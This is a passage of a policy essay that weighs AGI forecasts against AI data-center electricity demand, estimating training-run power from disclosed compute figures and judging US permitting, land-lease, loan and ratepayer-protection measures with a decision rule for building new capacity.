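Stargate is only part of OpenAI's supply, because OpenAI also rents from cloud providers. OpenAI's total capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts for the end of 2026. If those are right, OpenAI is growing faster than the 83% a year that Altman's 250-gigawatt goal requires, though that rate gets harder to sustain each year.

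OpenAI had internally forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. After the November 2026 elections, it was discussing whether to revise its expectations for that year, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

### How much power one model takes to train

Anthropic's forecasts look weakest on single training runs. On December 4, 2026, its chief science officer published the company's internal measurements of model quality in response to similar figures from OpenAI. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish then clarified that the figure covers reinforcement learning, the later stage where a model learns from the results of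 its own attempts at tasks (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*).

The arithmetic that earlier gave the output of a 5-gigawatt site also works in reverse:

1. An H100 at 40% utilization performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.
2. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21.
3. A run of 10^26 operations therefore needs about 29,000 chips.
4. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they draw about 40 megawatts.

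Anthropic had forecast that one run would use 2 gigawatts in 2027 and 5 gigawatts in 2028, about 50 and 120 times the result above. It gave no figure for 2026. If power per run had been growing at the 2.5-fold annual rate the company expected between 2027 and 2028, a 2026 run would have used 0.8 gigawatts, or 20 times that result.

Doing the same work faster would require more power. Finishing in 25 days instead of 100 would take 160 megawatts, and a 2-gigawatt site could in principle finish in about two days.

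The shortage of electricity does not explain why these runs were so small. New Carlisle alone has the computing power of 818,000 H100s, enough for 28 such runs at once. Anthropic could have put far more computing power into each model, but evidently had better uses for the chips.

Building a leading model may well take more than 40 megawatts, because Kaplan referred to most models, not all. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the backslashN post, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could therefore have used more than 10^26 operations. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take 200 megawatts on the same assumptions.

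Anthropic also has stronger models that it has not released. Kaplan's charts include three of them, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese outlet IT之家, so other developers may need more computing for comparable results.

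Research takes much more computing than the final training run, because developers try out ideas on smaller models, abandon runs that go badly and test the results. OpenAI used about half its computing in 2025 for research and training and half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. A rival estimated that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. A 40-megawatt training run would have used about 3% of that.

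Even a run ten times the size of those Kaplan described would need only 400 megawatts. For the 2027 forecast to come true with a 100-day run, Anthropic would have to train a model using about 5 × 10^27 operations, 50 times the figure it disclosed. Its November model may have come closer to that total, but the company has not said how much computing it took.

### How close models are to "powerful AI"

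Anthropic's definition requires Nobel-level ability in most disciplines and practical skills such as ordinary computer work. In mathematics, AI had reached that level by December 2026. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI used a method from his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page proof, signed by Claude, that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument.

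AI models have done less well at ordinary office work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own research and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and miss the most important findings.

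These results are compatible. A computer can check a proof, so thousands of agents can keep trying until one succeeds, but it is harder to check whether a research report has picked the right question. Epoch's test is small and covers one organization's work, but "most disciplines" include many where this kind of judgment matters.

The released models therefore did not meet Anthropic's definition in early December 2026. The forecast Anthropic gave the White House has a year left, and the narrower one on its website has a few months. The models are closer to meeting Altman's "AGI-ish" standard, an AI that a company could hire as a software engineer, and his deadline is more than two years away.

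### Why models improved faster than their power needs grew

In July 2025, Anthropic wrote that models' abilities grow predictably with "the compute and energy used to train them." This is true as far as it goes, but the number of operations is only part of what a model gets out of training:

*effective training compute = operations × algorithmic efficiency*

Algorithmic efficiency is how much a developer gets out of each operation. If it rises fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated in January 2025, a run of 10^26 operations in 2026 would achieve as much as one of 4 × 10^26 in 2025 or 1.6 × 10^27 in 2024. A company could therefore use the same chips and the same 40 megawatts every year and still produce better models.

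Several measurements suggest something like this happened. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of model capabilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. It notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of models that reason step by step and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. As of 2025, training power was doubling each year. At that rate, the largest run would have needed only about four times as much power in 2026 as in 2024.

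The recent gains have come from both stages of training. In the first, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and developers measure its errors as "loss." OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

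Progress in pretraining itself then sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed 13 OpenAI models and found that loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured loss on its own computer code, so the pace may differ for other text. Better algorithms may not explain all of the speedup, because loss also falls when a developer uses more computing or better data, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much of either it used. The evidence for better algorithms is stronger at Anthropic, because Kaplan published falling losses while most of the company's models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

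Computing power still matters as algorithms improve. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many algorithmic improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A researcher who tested it only on the small run might discard it. Finding such techniques takes large experiments, which helps explain why Anthropic wants gigawatts for research even if its finished models need far less.

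Total demand follows different arithmetic:

*growth in power = growth in computing ÷ growth in chips' energy efficiency*

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since mid-2024, and the record for power has doubled every ten months. Each year, the computing record grew 3.3-fold and the power record 2.3-fold. Chips delivered about 40% more computing per unit of power each year, but the number companies bought grew much faster.

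Customer demand is a large part of the reason. The price of a fixed level of model performance has been falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. By 2026, good evidence supported Nadella's prediction that cheaper AI would lead to more total use. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, and Epoch AI reported that the price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year. Rental prices would have fallen if efficiency had been growing faster than demand.

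The mathematical proofs also required inference. OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked for a combined 880,000 hours on one problem. A company that can get results this way can use almost any amount of computing without training a larger model.

Growth could still slow for lack of money. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of American economic output. OpenAI and Anthropic can grow for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips, since they had only 15 to 20% at the end of 2025. After that, for them to keep quadrupling their computing power, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending every year.

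Anthropic may therefore prove right about the total but have overestimated its largest component, training runs, which it expected to take 20 to 25 of the 50 gigawatts in 2028. If five companies each used half a gigawatt for their best model that year, those runs would take 2.5 gigawatts, or 5% of the total. The other 95% would go to experiments, customers and the many companies that use AI chips for other purposes, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

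## Whether the policies depend on the forecasts being right

Whether AGI forecasts led the government to adopt a measure is a separate question from whether the measure would be worth having if the forecasts were wrong. A president might lease out federal land because he expects early AGI, and the lease could still be a good deal if AGI takes 30 years. Loan guarantees for a data center could lose taxpayers money if AI disappoints, even if Congress approved them to create jobs.

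### What else could have caused the policies

At least five other explanations for the policies compete with the AGI forecasts. Nearly all the explanations predict that the government would support some kind of construction, so a useful test is whether each one also predicts the details of what it did.

Older plans to cut regulation depend least on the forecasts being right. Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, describes BAAJA as the culmination of years of lobbying to make it easier to build energy projects, factories and telecommunications networks. The head of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said it was an honor to "watch years of work become law." The Institute for Progress divides the bill into 12 topics, including hydropower, mining and historic preservation, and only one is protecting ratepayers from data centers, though a senior House Democrat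 told Heatmap that the bill was really "about" data centers. Trump's energy emergency was also an older plan, which he promised months before Altman's phone call.

**Ordinary growth in demand** explains the attention to transmission lines and grid connections. According to CSIS, national electricity use had hardly grown since 2007, so a generation of utility managers and regulators had no experience of rising demand. Chip and battery factories were increasing demand along with AI. But the government left wind and solar off its list of favored power sources, which it would not have done if it were worried only about supply.

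**Competition with China** appears in many official speeches and documents. If it explained the policies, Trump would be expected to favor the power sources that companies can build fastest and to require AI companies to protect their models from theft, but he did neither. An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that there is no race because Chinese and American developers have completely different goals. If that is right, the race is a poor justification for the policies, but officials who believed in it could still have acted on it.

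**Jobs** explain the political support for these policies better than they explain the choice of data centers, since a government that mainly wanted permanent jobs would be unlikely to choose that industry. The White House opened its fact sheet on BAAJA with faster permits, lower costs and more American jobs, and Geman reports that many influential unions supported the law.

The profit motive explains the companies' requests well, because faster permits and cheaper loans would benefit them with or without AGI. It explains the government's decisions less well, since the administration ruled out a backstop for OpenAI and Congress raised data centers' transmission charges.

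The best evidence that AGI forecasts directly influenced policy is the advice that a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, gave on the AI Action Plan. The foundation gave three reasons for its recommendations: competition with China, heavy regulation of physical industries, and the approach of AGI. It cited forecasts that AI could replace much computer-based work as early as 2026, and that robots could assemble a car from written instructions by 2030. It asked Trump to replace Biden's order on federal land, drop the clean-power rules and exclude data centers from detailed NEPA review. Trump did much of this in July 2025. However, the foundation mainly cited China's new power plants to justify emergency powers, and in 2024 it had already proposed leasing federal land.

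Forecasts probably had more influence through investors. Altman said that OpenAI would not build on such a scale if its models were never going to improve. Sarah Myers West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, told the Senate Banking Committee that AI companies had started borrowing heavily partly because of a perceived race to AGI. *AI and the American Dream* (Myers West, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026. Spending on that scale raises demand for electricity, and the resulting higher bills anger voters. A member of Congress could then vote to charge data centers more without having heard an AGI forecast.

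Some of the "ordinary" demand therefore exists because investors believed the forecasts, though nobody has measured how much. Anthropic's revenue growth in 2026 suggests that much of the ordinary demand would exist without the forecasts, since customers were paying for what the models could already do.

### AI Now's argument

The AI Now Institute has made the fullest case that AGI forecasts serve the companies that issue them. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of Brennan, Kak and Myers West's *Artificial Power* (2025), calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments." The case has four steps:

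1. Companies describe AGI as close but define it vaguely, so nobody can easily prove them wrong.
2. They attribute almost unlimited benefits to it, such as curing diseases, so any present cost looks small.
3. Investors and governments keep paying for chips, power and buildings in the hope of those benefits.
4. If the benefits don't arrive, the public carries part of the loss.

The chapter's best example is Eric Schmidt's argument that people were not set up to coordinate against climate change and that AI had the better chance of solving it. On that reasoning, emissions are never a reason to reject a data center. The chapter also cites OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which reportedly defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. In another chapter, the AI Now Institute calls public investment in AI infrastructure "at best a hedge, and at worst a subsidy" for the companies'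 bets. It adds that fossil fuel supporters use the urgency of AI to justify expanding fossil fuels.

AI Now compares this with the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative. Officials hoped for new military abilities and feared that Japan would dominate AI. The program failed to meet its goals.

Some of the evidence is out of date. AI Now cites a survey published in March 2025, in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The models that proved famous theorems in 2026 also relied on newer training methods, so the survey is little help in judging them. A forecast can also be both profitable and correct, so a critic who wants to show that a company is wrong about AGI needs evidence about AI, not just about the company's motives.

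AI Now has a stronger argument about who pays, although direct federal aid has been small. Myers West told the Senate that a bailout was "arguably already underway," citing examples that include federal land and a $1 billion federal loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, which will supply Microsoft. That loan is about one seven-hundredth of what the four companies expected to spend in 2026. Electricity customers have more at stake, because data centers have already added far more than $1 billion to PJM's capacity costs.

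AGI has worked badly as an argument for winning over the public, though investors have been far more receptive to it. OpenAI dropped AGI from its written requests, and most Americans oppose data centers near their homes.

The best reply to AI Now comes from the Institute for Progress, which argues that the country best at building training infrastructure will have outsized influence over AI, because companies must train a model before anyone can use it. Data centers in the United States are easier for American officials to oversee and for American intelligence services to protect. A thief who copies a model can run it for far less than it cost to train. The institute therefore proposes giving data centers faster access to power in exchange for better security.

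This reply doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, only on models being valuable enough to steal, and such models already exist. The public would also get something in return for its help. But the reply defends a bargain that the government abandoned when Trump revoked Biden's security conditions and kept the offer of land. And if a leading model can be trained with tens or hundreds of megawatts, the United States can keep training at home without tens of gigawatts of new power.

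AI Now and the Institute for Progress agree on more than their language suggests, since both want conditions on government support. In a 2026 essay in The Nation, AI Now's leaders object to "unconditional government support," which companies defend as the way to reach AGI before China does. The Institute for Progress would choose security conditions, while AI Now would start with protection for workers and households.

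### Which measures need early AGI

The table considers three possibilities: AGI arrives within about two years, it takes decades, or it arrives but needs little extra electricity.

| Measure | AGI comes soon | AGI comes late | AGI needs little extra power | Need for early AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitting reform | Too late to help create it, but helps power it | Still helps lines, plants and factories | Still helps other projects | Low |
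| Leases of federal land | Most sites open afterward | Useful if demand for AI keeps growing | Some sites may stay unfinished | Low to moderate |
| Cost-sharing rules | Useful | Useful | Most useful, because projects fail | None |
| Numerical power targets | Might prove right | Companies build too much too early | Largely wasted unless others need the power | High |
| Emergency orders | Can help within months | Normal procedures have time to work | Customers pay for plants they don't need | High, unless there is another shortage |
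| Loans and guarantees for data centers | Borrowers probably repay | Taxpayers may lose money | Taxpayers may lose money | High |

There are many reasons for **permitting reform** that don't depend on AI. Evergreen Action reports that a transmission line can take up to 17 years to permit, compared with less than three for a gas pipeline. It says a clean grid would need about 5,000 miles of new high-voltage lines a year, and the country built around 300 in 2024. The drawbacks of reform don't depend on AI either. Geman reports critics' complaints that BAAJA weakens environmental protection and reduces the role of Native American tribes in historic preservation reviews. Someone who values those safeguards highly might give them up only for an emergency, so the AGI forecast would matter to that person.

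Leases of government land put little public money at risk if the developer pays for everything, including removal of the buildings. The government gives up other uses of the land, but it can limit that loss by taking back a site if the developer misses construction deadlines.

**Numerical targets** depend most on forecasts, and they can be hard to interpret. According to CSIS, when PJM plans for peak demand it counts a gas plant at 78% of its nominal capacity, a nuclear plant at 95% and a solar farm at 13%. OpenAI's target of 100 gigawatts a year could therefore mean anything from 13 to 95 gigawatts at peak demand.

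**Emergency orders** need a shortage that is only months away. An AGI forecast could point to such a shortage if companies already had chips waiting for power, but a forecast of AGI in 2030 could not. CSIS judged that the administration was unlikely to need emergency powers broadly to keep coal plants open, because rising demand was already leading owners to postpone closures. Keeping coal plants open frees new plants to serve data centers, because a utility must replace a retired plant before it takes on new customers. But about 70% of American coal capacity is at least 40 years old, so postponing closures delays much of that replacement until the 2030s.

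Loan guarantees expose taxpayers to losses if the forecasts are wrong. The risk also depends on what the loan pays for. The owner of the Three Mile Island reactor can sell its power to someone else if Microsoft no longer wants it, and a transformer factory can supply any utility. A half-empty AI data center with aging chips has fewer other uses. On its website about data center policy, the AI Now Institute urges Congress to oversee the loans, guarantees and purchase agreements that Trump's July 2025 order allows.

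### When to build one more gigawatt

Planners have to decide before they know how much power AI will need. A standard rule from the study of inventories helps. Let *p* be the probability that an extra unit of power will be needed, C_over the cost of building it if it isn't needed, and C_under the cost of lacking it if it is. Then build the unit if:

*p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)*

A planner who doesn't build loses C_under with probability *p*, and one who builds loses C_over with probability 1 − *p*. Building has the lower expected loss when *p* × C_under is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_over, which rearranges to the rule.

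If a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus, for example, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. Planners should keep adding units until the chance that demand will exceed capacity falls to 25%. They should therefore build more than their middle forecast calls for, and a plant that later stands idle doesn't prove that they decided badly.

An AI company's threshold is much lower. Leaving chips idle for lack of power costs about 20 times as much as paying for unused power, according to figures from the Institute for Progress. The threshold is therefore 1 / (1 + 20), or just under 5%, so a sensible company will try to secure power even if it has only a one-in-twenty chance of using it.

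This helps explain why requests for grid connections exceed construction by so much. Loris reports in *Speed to Power*, a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, that large customers in Texas had requested 226 gigawatts by the end of 2025, up from 63 gigawatts a year earlier. Data centers accounted for seven in ten of the requests, and Loris expects much of the total demand never to appear. Companies can afford to make many requests because a request costs far less than the power itself.

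The rule also shows when an AGI forecast changes the right decision. The example below uses two invented probabilities: a 25% threshold and a 40% chance that AGI comes soon.

| Unit of power | Chance of need if AGI comes soon | Chance of need if it doesn't | Overall chance | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next gigawatt | 90% | 60% | 72% | Yes |
| The last gigawatt of a very large target | 60% | 5% | 27% | Yes, barely |

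If the chance of early AGI drops from 40% to 30%, the overall chance for the next gigawatt is still 69%, and the planner should build it. For the last gigawatt, the overall chance falls to about 22%, which is below the threshold. So a planner has to take a position on the AGI debate for the last few plants but not for the first few.

The rule treats building as a single decision, which makes large programs look better than they are. Planners can often build some of the plants, wait a year to see how much power AI companies use, and then decide on the rest. Waiting takes time, but it may avoid an expensive mistake.

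### A power plant whose customer leaves

The rule does not specify who pays C_over. Suppose that a utility builds a 1-gigawatt gas plant for a data center, and the data center closes after five years. All the numbers here are illustrative:

- The plant costs $2.5 billion. The utility recovers this with 7% interest in 30 equal annual payments of $201 million.
- The data center makes the payments for its first five years.
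- After it leaves, the utility sells the plant's power to other buyers and earns $120 million a year after fuel and operating costs.

By then the data center has paid about $1 billion, but $2.35 billion of the plant's cost remains because the early payments go mostly to interest, as with a mortgage. The utility needs $201 million a year and earns $120 million, leaving it $81 million short each year for 25 years. At 7% interest, that shortfall is equivalent to losing about $950 million on the day the data center closes.

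If ratepayers are liable, they cover the whole shortfall. Spread over two million households, that would be about $41 per household each year for 25 years.

Now suppose the data center's owner had signed a 15-year minimum-payment contract, which requires it to cover the plant's cost, less any income from other buyers, whether or not it uses the power. The White House and governors proposed the same term for contracts in PJM's special auction.

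| Contract | Loss to the data center's owner | Loss to ratepayers |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $950 million |
| 15 years | $570 million | $380 million |
| 30 years | $950 million | $0 |

The 15-year contract leaves ratepayers with 40% of the loss, because the plant takes twice that long to pay off. Regulators could protect ratepayers from this loss with a longer contract, faster repayment or an exit fee equal to the remaining shortfall.

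A contract is worth little if the data center's owner goes bankrupt. Utilities can ask for collateral, such as a bank's promise to pay, but they may ask for too little. Data centers are most likely to fail together, after a slump in the whole AI industry, and many power plants would then need new buyers at once. If income from other buyers fell to $40 million a year, the total loss would double to about $1.9 billion. The owner's share under the 15-year contract would be $1.1 billion, and collateral of $570 million would cover only about half of that.

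The New Republic's *Bombs and Porn Are Bad Reasons to Build More Data Centers* reports that Louisiana regulators let the utility Entergy build three gas plants, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, for Meta's Hyperion data center. Meta was also planning to fund seven gas plants totaling 5.2 gigawatts. Loris cites a Grid Strategies estimate that utilities could be overestimating demand from the largest cloud companies by as much as 25 gigawatts. At an illustrative price of $2.5 billion per gigawatt, 25 gigawatts of surplus capacity would cost more than $60 billion.

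Data centers that stay can lower other customers' electricity bills. Loris points to a Lawrence Berkeley study which found that electricity prices fell in the states where demand grew most between 2019 and 2025. More customers were sharing the fixed cost of the grid. The researchers warned that this would not always happen, particularly if demand outgrew supply or large customers didn't pay for the power lines they needed.

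The contract also improves the decision to build. Without one, the data center's owner pays nothing for an unneeded plant, so its C_over and threshold are both zero, and it gains from requesting the plant however unlikely it is to need it. Under a 30-year contract, the owner would bear the full $950 million loss if the plant weren't needed, which gives it a reason to forecast honestly. Regulators then no longer have to judge whether AGI is near, because the company that believes the forecast bears the loss if it is wrong.

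### The timing problem

Power plants that companies start planning in 2026 can't help create AGI in 2027. Because of the turbine backlog, a new gas plant would probably open too late even for Altman's deadline of January 2029.

The case for building new power plants to get AGI is weaker if AGI arrives very early, and the case for hurrying is weaker if it arrives very late. Faster permits affect the outcome only if AGI arrives in between. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant would open in 2031 with faster permits and in 2033 without them. If companies build AGI in 2029, the plant won't be open in either case, and if they build it in 2036, it will be open in both. The faster permit can make a difference to AGI only between 2031 and 2033, a window as long as the time it saves. AGI is much less likely to arrive in those two years than to arrive at all.

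Supporters of rapid building have a strong counterargument. The country will need power to use AGI. A system that could do most office and laboratory work would be worth running in enormous numbers. If each AI agent kept one H100 busy, at 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment, a gigawatt could run about 700,000 of them around the clock. On the same rough assumption, the 880,000 agent-hours that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem would need a gigawatt for about 75 minutes. A country with 50 gigawatts could work on many more problems at once than a country with five. Companies could also use the new power to train later models.

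If this is right, AGI makes a power shortage far more damaging, which raises C_under and lowers the threshold. Planners should then build more, even though the plants will open after AGI arrives. The argument would be even stronger if a rival country had comparable models and more power to run them.

The answer has two weaknesses. First, AI could also reduce the power it needs by designing better chips and algorithms, and companies can adopt better algorithms much faster than anyone can build a gas plant. Second, although cheaper AI has led to more use so far, nobody knows whether use would keep growing fast enough after AGI to offset those savings.

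The argument is also weak on who should pay for the power. Companies would use it to run a product they sell, and if AGI is as valuable as they expect, they can easily afford the electricity. They may still need help with permits, because companies can't approve their own transmission lines. The argument is therefore a much stronger case for faster approvals than for subsidies or guarantees.

Energy projects also typically take longer to pay for themselves than an AI data center remains useful, according to the Institute for Progress. A power plant developer who expects AGI in two years still has to find buyers for the plant's electricity in 20 years. This is a reason to prefer plants and power lines that can serve other customers, and sites where other customers exist.

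### Reformers, consumer advocates and supporters of a slower pace

The case for permitting reform mostly doesn't depend on the AGI forecast. In 2025 the Institute for Progress built its case on AI and security, but when it explained BAAJA a year later, it emphasized lower energy bills, energy security and new infrastructure, including housing and transportation. It also argues more generally that investors demand higher returns when they can't predict how long a permit will take, so delays make power more expensive even for projects that eventually succeed. The Foundation for American Innovation cited dates for AGI but also asked for policies "robust to a wide range of possible scenarios." Permitting reform meets that standard more easily than the emergency powers the foundation also requested.

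Loris would go further and let private companies build data center power systems that are physically separate from the public grid. Investors would then bear the whole cost of a wrong forecast. But a separate plant can't sell its power to other customers if its data center closes, so the total loss is larger, even though no household pays for it. It also can't supply nearby customers during a heat wave.

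Consumer advocates care less about when AGI arrives than about whose money is at risk. They want long contracts, collateral and exit fees, most of which are up to the states to impose. The AI Now Institute thinks state governments are best placed to provide most ratepayer protection, and it also wants to repeal or limit data centers' tax breaks. Evergreen Action argues that BAAJA sets a national minimum, so that families don't have to pay if a data center closes or never opens. Geman expects new lobbying over how federal agencies carry out the payment rules, and the details of those rules will determine how much protection households get.

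People who want to slow construction disagree about AGI. Senator Sanders takes the executives' warnings seriously and wants time to prepare. Someone who thinks early AGI would be dangerous will see extra computing power as harmful even when companies use all of it. In the decision rule, that harm counts against building, so for that person a forecast that AGI is near becomes a reason not to build. Halting new power plants would still do little to prevent AGI in 2027, for the same reason that building them would do little to bring it about. Stopping work on data centers that are about to open would do more.

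The AI Now Institute starts from the opposite view, that the companies exaggerate how close AGI is. In April 2026 it published a toolkit of state and local policies to stop what it called rampant expansion. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) also denies that data center construction is inevitable. It attributes the boom to political decisions about subsidies, taxes and regulation, and argues that the government could use the same powers for public goals.

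These critics would object to the decision rule itself if planners counted only money. Minimum-payment contracts don't cover the loss of a wetland or a quiet neighborhood, and a town suffers that loss even if the forecast is right and the data center runs at full power for 30 years.
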